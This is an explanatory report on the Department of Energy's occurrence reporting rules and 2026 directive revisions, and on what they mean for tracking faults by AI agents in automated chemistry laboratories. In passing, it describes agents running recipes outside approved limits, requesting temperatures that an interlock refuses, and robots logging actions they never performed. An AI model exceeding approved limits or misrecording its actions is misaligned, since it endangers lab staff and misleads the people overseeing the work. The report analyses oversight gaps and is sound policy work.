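| Low | A broken arm, or a hazardous release from containment | Within 2 hours | Within 10 business days | 2,309 (57.3%) |
| Informational | A near miss | By the end of the next business day | Within 10 business days, or a local record only | 1,349 (33.5%) |

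The Department of Energy's *ORPS Fiscal Years 2022-2025 In Review* (2026) counts 4,027 reports in the ORPS database. The annual number rose from 947 in fiscal 2022 to 1,104 in 2023, then fell to 917 in 2025. The reports include 72 fires, four explosions and 288 near misses. The Office of Science, which oversees Argonne, Berkeley, Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest, accounted for 519 reports, or about 13 percent. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, accounted for 1,814.

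These figures are a poor measure of safety, and DOE warns against using them as one. The increase in 2023 coincided with a cluster of faults in one site's fire protection system. Laboratories could also record many informational events only internally, so the true number of those events is probably higher.

### Would a report show that software planned the work?

None of the 70 reporting criteria depends on who or what planned the work, so a report would not necessarily show that an AI agent was involved. The first notice had to cover the location, the time of discovery, a description of the event, its effect on operations and the immediate response. The writer could mention an AI agent in the description but didn't have to. Final reports on high-level events also needed cause codes, which a separate DOE standard defines. One of those codes may fit a planning error by software, but only about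 9 percent of reports had to include them.

DOE's totals don't separate events that involved robots or automated laboratories, so they can't show whether any occurred. Finding out would require searching the individual reports, and a search for "robot" would miss any report that named only the instrument.

A bigger problem is that the criteria mostly cover injuries, releases and serious disruption. The table applies these criteria to hypothetical events at an automated chemistry laboratory.

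| Event | Level under Order 232.2A |
|---|---|
| A robot arm hits a technician who reaches into its enclosure | High |
| Toxic gas escapes from a sealed enclosure into the room | Low |
| A small fire burns out in five minutes, and work soon resumes | No specific criterion |
| A sealed tube bursts overnight without setting off an alarm | Probably no specific criterion |
| A robot runs a recipe outside the approved limits, without harm | No specific criterion |
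| An agent requests 900 °C, and an interlock refuses | No specific criterion |

The burst tube could go unreported because the order required a report of an explosion only if it disrupted normal operations. The order defined a disruption as an alarm, evacuation or emergency response that led people to suspend work. An explosion in an empty room at night might cause none of these.

The reporting of near misses has a similar gap. An event counted as a near miss only if something unexpected happened and nobody got hurt mainly because of luck. If a robot throws a vial against the wall of its enclosure, the event is not a near miss, because the wall protected people. The better an automated laboratory protects its staff, the fewer of its faults DOE learns about. That is reasonable for a system meant to prevent injuries, but it leaves out evidence about the software, and another laboratory may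 be running the same software on an open bench with no enclosure.

A stricter rule required contractors at nuclear facilities to report any violation of certain approved safety limits, even one that did no harm. A similar rule for automated laboratories would cover the recipe in the fifth row of the table.

Managers could still report any event they considered important for safety, under a criterion for "management concerns." At Berkeley Lab, the director of the division where the event happens decides whether to do so. This criterion has historically accounted for about 30 percent of the lab's reports, according to Berkeley Lab (2024), compared with about 19 percent across DOE in fiscal 2022 to 2025. Berkeley's managers may be more willing to use it, but the lab is also exempt from most of the nuclear criteria, which would raise the share by itself. The lab usually uses its own system to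 record events that meet no criterion. Any record of A-Lab's jammed racks and spilled samples would probably be there.

### What changed in August 2026

DOE released the first results of its Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative, formerly called Project Velocity, on August 13, 2026. Berkeley Lab (2026) and ExchangeMonitor's *Rebranded DOE initiative meant to review operation at national labs* (2026) give a figure of about 58 directives revised or cancelled, but two members of Congress count 46 revised and four cancelled, or 50 in all. None of these sources explains the difference.

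Order 232.2A, which covered occurrence reporting, and Order 231.1B, which covered injury reporting, were removed from Fermilab's contract on August 18. The contract list shows no replacement for either order, and no newer version appears to be public. Other laboratories may still have to follow the old orders until their contracts change. An earlier list from the University of California, which operates Berkeley Lab, includes both.

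Facilities under DOE's Office of Nuclear Energy have separate rules. Since August 2025, they have followed the Department of Energy's *Office of Nuclear Energy Occurrence Reporting and Processing of Operations Information* (2025) and its companion order on injuries and other safety data, *Environment, Safety and Health Reporting* (2025).

Part 851 still requires all contractors to record and report injuries accurately and "consistent with DOE reporting directives," according to the Department of Energy's *Recordkeeping and reporting*. If the main directive is gone, it is unclear what they must send to DOE and in what form. Fermilab's contract still includes DOE's order on accident investigations, so a serious accident there could lead to a formal inquiry. Smaller faults that might have given a warning are more likely to go unreported outside the laboratory.

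**Operating experience.** DOE's program for sharing lessons between sites has changed much less. The new order, *DOE Corporate Operating Experience Program* (2026), opens nearly identically to the 2011 version of the same name. It still requires DOE offices to "routinely screen and assess" experience from inside and outside the department. Contractors must add a lesson to a shared database if it is relevant to other sites and could help prevent incidents, improve performance or save money.

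A fault in an AI agent that several laboratories use would easily qualify as a lesson to share under the order. But someone first has to recognize the lesson, and the order sets no deadline for sharing it. The old rules set a two-hour deadline for reporting a serious event, even if no one yet understood what had gone wrong.

The new order also directs headquarters staff to analyze occurrence reports and lists "daily occurrence summaries" among their products. This work depends on receiving the reports. DOE may expect contractors to keep sending them, or it may have revised the orders without making them fully consistent.

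The Department of Energy's (DOE's) new *Conduct of Operations* (2026) keeps DOE's facility representatives and requires operators to tell their supervisors promptly about abnormal conditions. It has no section on investigating accidents or reporting them to DOE. It applies only to nuclear facilities unless a DOE program office extends it, so it probably does not cover most robotic chemistry laboratories.

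### New limits on independent reviews

The order on independent oversight changed more. The table compares the Department of Energy's *Independent Oversight Program* (2015), as amended in January 2026, with *Independent Oversight Program* (2026), which replaced it that August.

| Subject | Old order | New order |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with other reviews | No ban in the planning rules | Must not duplicate the contractor's assurance system or other recent or planned reviews |
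| Reviewing plans to fix problems | If the assessment office's director chose to, or a DOE manager asked | If a DOE manager asks |
| Following up on findings | Required, including checks that fixes worked | No longer among the rules on corrective action |
| Response to an imminent danger | DOE managers inform the assessment office and the senior official for the program within 10 working days | They inform the senior official within 5 working days |

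The ban on duplication could have the largest effect. The assessment office may not repeat a topic that DOE or the contractor reviewed in the previous 12 months or plans to review in the next 12. If a contractor reviews the safety of its laboratory robots at least every two years, that topic will always be off limits, because either the last review or the next planned one will fall within 12 months.

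The order still lets the assessment office look into "material concerns" about whether an overlapping review was adequate. The office must also evaluate how well contractors manage safety, including their assurance systems. Its remaining independence will depend on how DOE reconciles these duties with the ban. If the office has to show that a contractor's review was inadequate before it can look at the laboratory, it may have trouble finding problems that the contractor missed.

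The ban is defensible because every inspection takes staff time, and two teams asking the same questions may learn little more than one. But a second team is useful when the first lacks the right expertise. For example, a contractor's safety staff may know a lot about solvents but very little about how language models fail.

### The dispute over the changes

DOE says the initiative removes outdated and duplicative rules. According to its *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026), Congress, the National Academies, government auditors and others have criticized needless complexity in the directives for over 30 years. The department says it consulted laboratory leaders and subject-matter experts, and kept strong protections for workers, the public and the environment. Berkeley Lab also says modernization doesn't weaken DOE's commitment to safety standards.

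Much of the safety system remains in place, including Part 851 and Integrated Safety Management. But DOE's announcement doesn't mention occurrence reporting or explain why the department no longer needs a common system. In a January 2026 summary, DOE called the reporting database "foundational."

On November 20, 2026, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrats on the two subcommittees that oversee DOE's funding, asked DOE's acting Inspector General to review the initiative. In their letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), they write that the changes "eliminate standardized occurrence and injury reporting," which is consistent with Fermilab's contract list. They also object to the loss of formal ways to resolve disputes. This probably refers to Order 442.2, on professional disagreements about safety, which was removed from Fermilab's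 contract on the same day as the reporting orders.

Murray and Kaptur raised four main questions:

- Who took part in the decisions, and did contractors propose or draft any of the new wording?
- What safety analysis did DOE carry out, and was saving money the main reason for the changes?
- Do the changes make it harder for DOE to monitor contractors and hold them accountable?
- Will DOE still detect rising costs, worker exposures and other problems early?

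The letter doesn't cite an accident that the changes caused, which isn't surprising after three months. Its second question, whether DOE compared the value of occurrence reports with the cost of writing them, may be the most useful, because publishing any such analysis would settle part of the argument. Murray and Kaptur requested a briefing within 30 days, by December 20, on the scope and timing of a review.

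### The proposed change to Part 851

In January, the Department of Energy proposed amending Part 851 in *Worker Safety and Health Requirements To Support Reform of Nuclear Reactor Testing* (2026). This proposal is separate from the directives initiative. It follows an executive order on testing new reactors and is meant to speed up DOE's Reactor Pilot Program, according to Nuclear News' *DOE looks to streamline worker safety and health regs* (2026).

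The proposal would turn an appendix of the regulation into nonbinding guidance for contractors working under the Office of Nuclear Energy, according to AIHA (2026). The appendix includes the rules on biosafety committees and explosives, so the change could affect an automated laboratory at one of that office's sites, such as Idaho National Laboratory. The rules would still apply to Argonne, Berkeley, Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest because those laboratories work under the Office of Science. The proposal had not taken effect by mid-July 2026.

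### Learning from faults in automated laboratories

Shared reporting matters most for rare faults that several laboratories have in common. Suppose ten laboratories use the same AI agent, each runs 100 campaigns a year, and a flaw in the agent causes a fault in one campaign out of 1,000. The chance that a particular laboratory sees the fault at least twice in a year, often enough to suspect a pattern, is only about 0.5 percent. For all ten together, with 1,000 campaigns, the chance is

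1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ − (1,000 × 0.001 × 0.999⁹⁹⁹) ≈ 0.26, or 26 percent.

The laboratories gain this advantage only if they share their records and describe the same fault in similar terms. If one records "operator error," another "furnace fault" and a third nothing, no one will see the pattern in a shared database. DOE's old system provided common criteria but no field for the software. Letting each contractor choose its own criteria could make the records even harder to compare.

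A useful report on an automated experiment would need only a few extra details:

- whether a person or software chose the experiment, and which version of the software
- the limits that people had approved
- the command that the software sent, and what the equipment actually did
- which safeguard stopped the problem, if any did

Automated laboratories can readily provide this information because their computers can record every command and sensor reading, whereas a chemist working by hand may not remember the exact temperature an hour later. The logs will be useful only if the laboratory keeps them and someone checks them against the equipment, since a robot may record that it moved a vial it never picked up.

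Laboratories can already share such lessons under the new operating experience order, and Brookhaven's planned "failure atlas" of laboratory robots could give them another place to do so. These records should also include requests that a safeguard blocked. In the Toronto campaign, the log of 12 refused or deferred requests showed how the agent behaved near the limits of its permissions, although no event occurred that DOE's old criteria would have covered.
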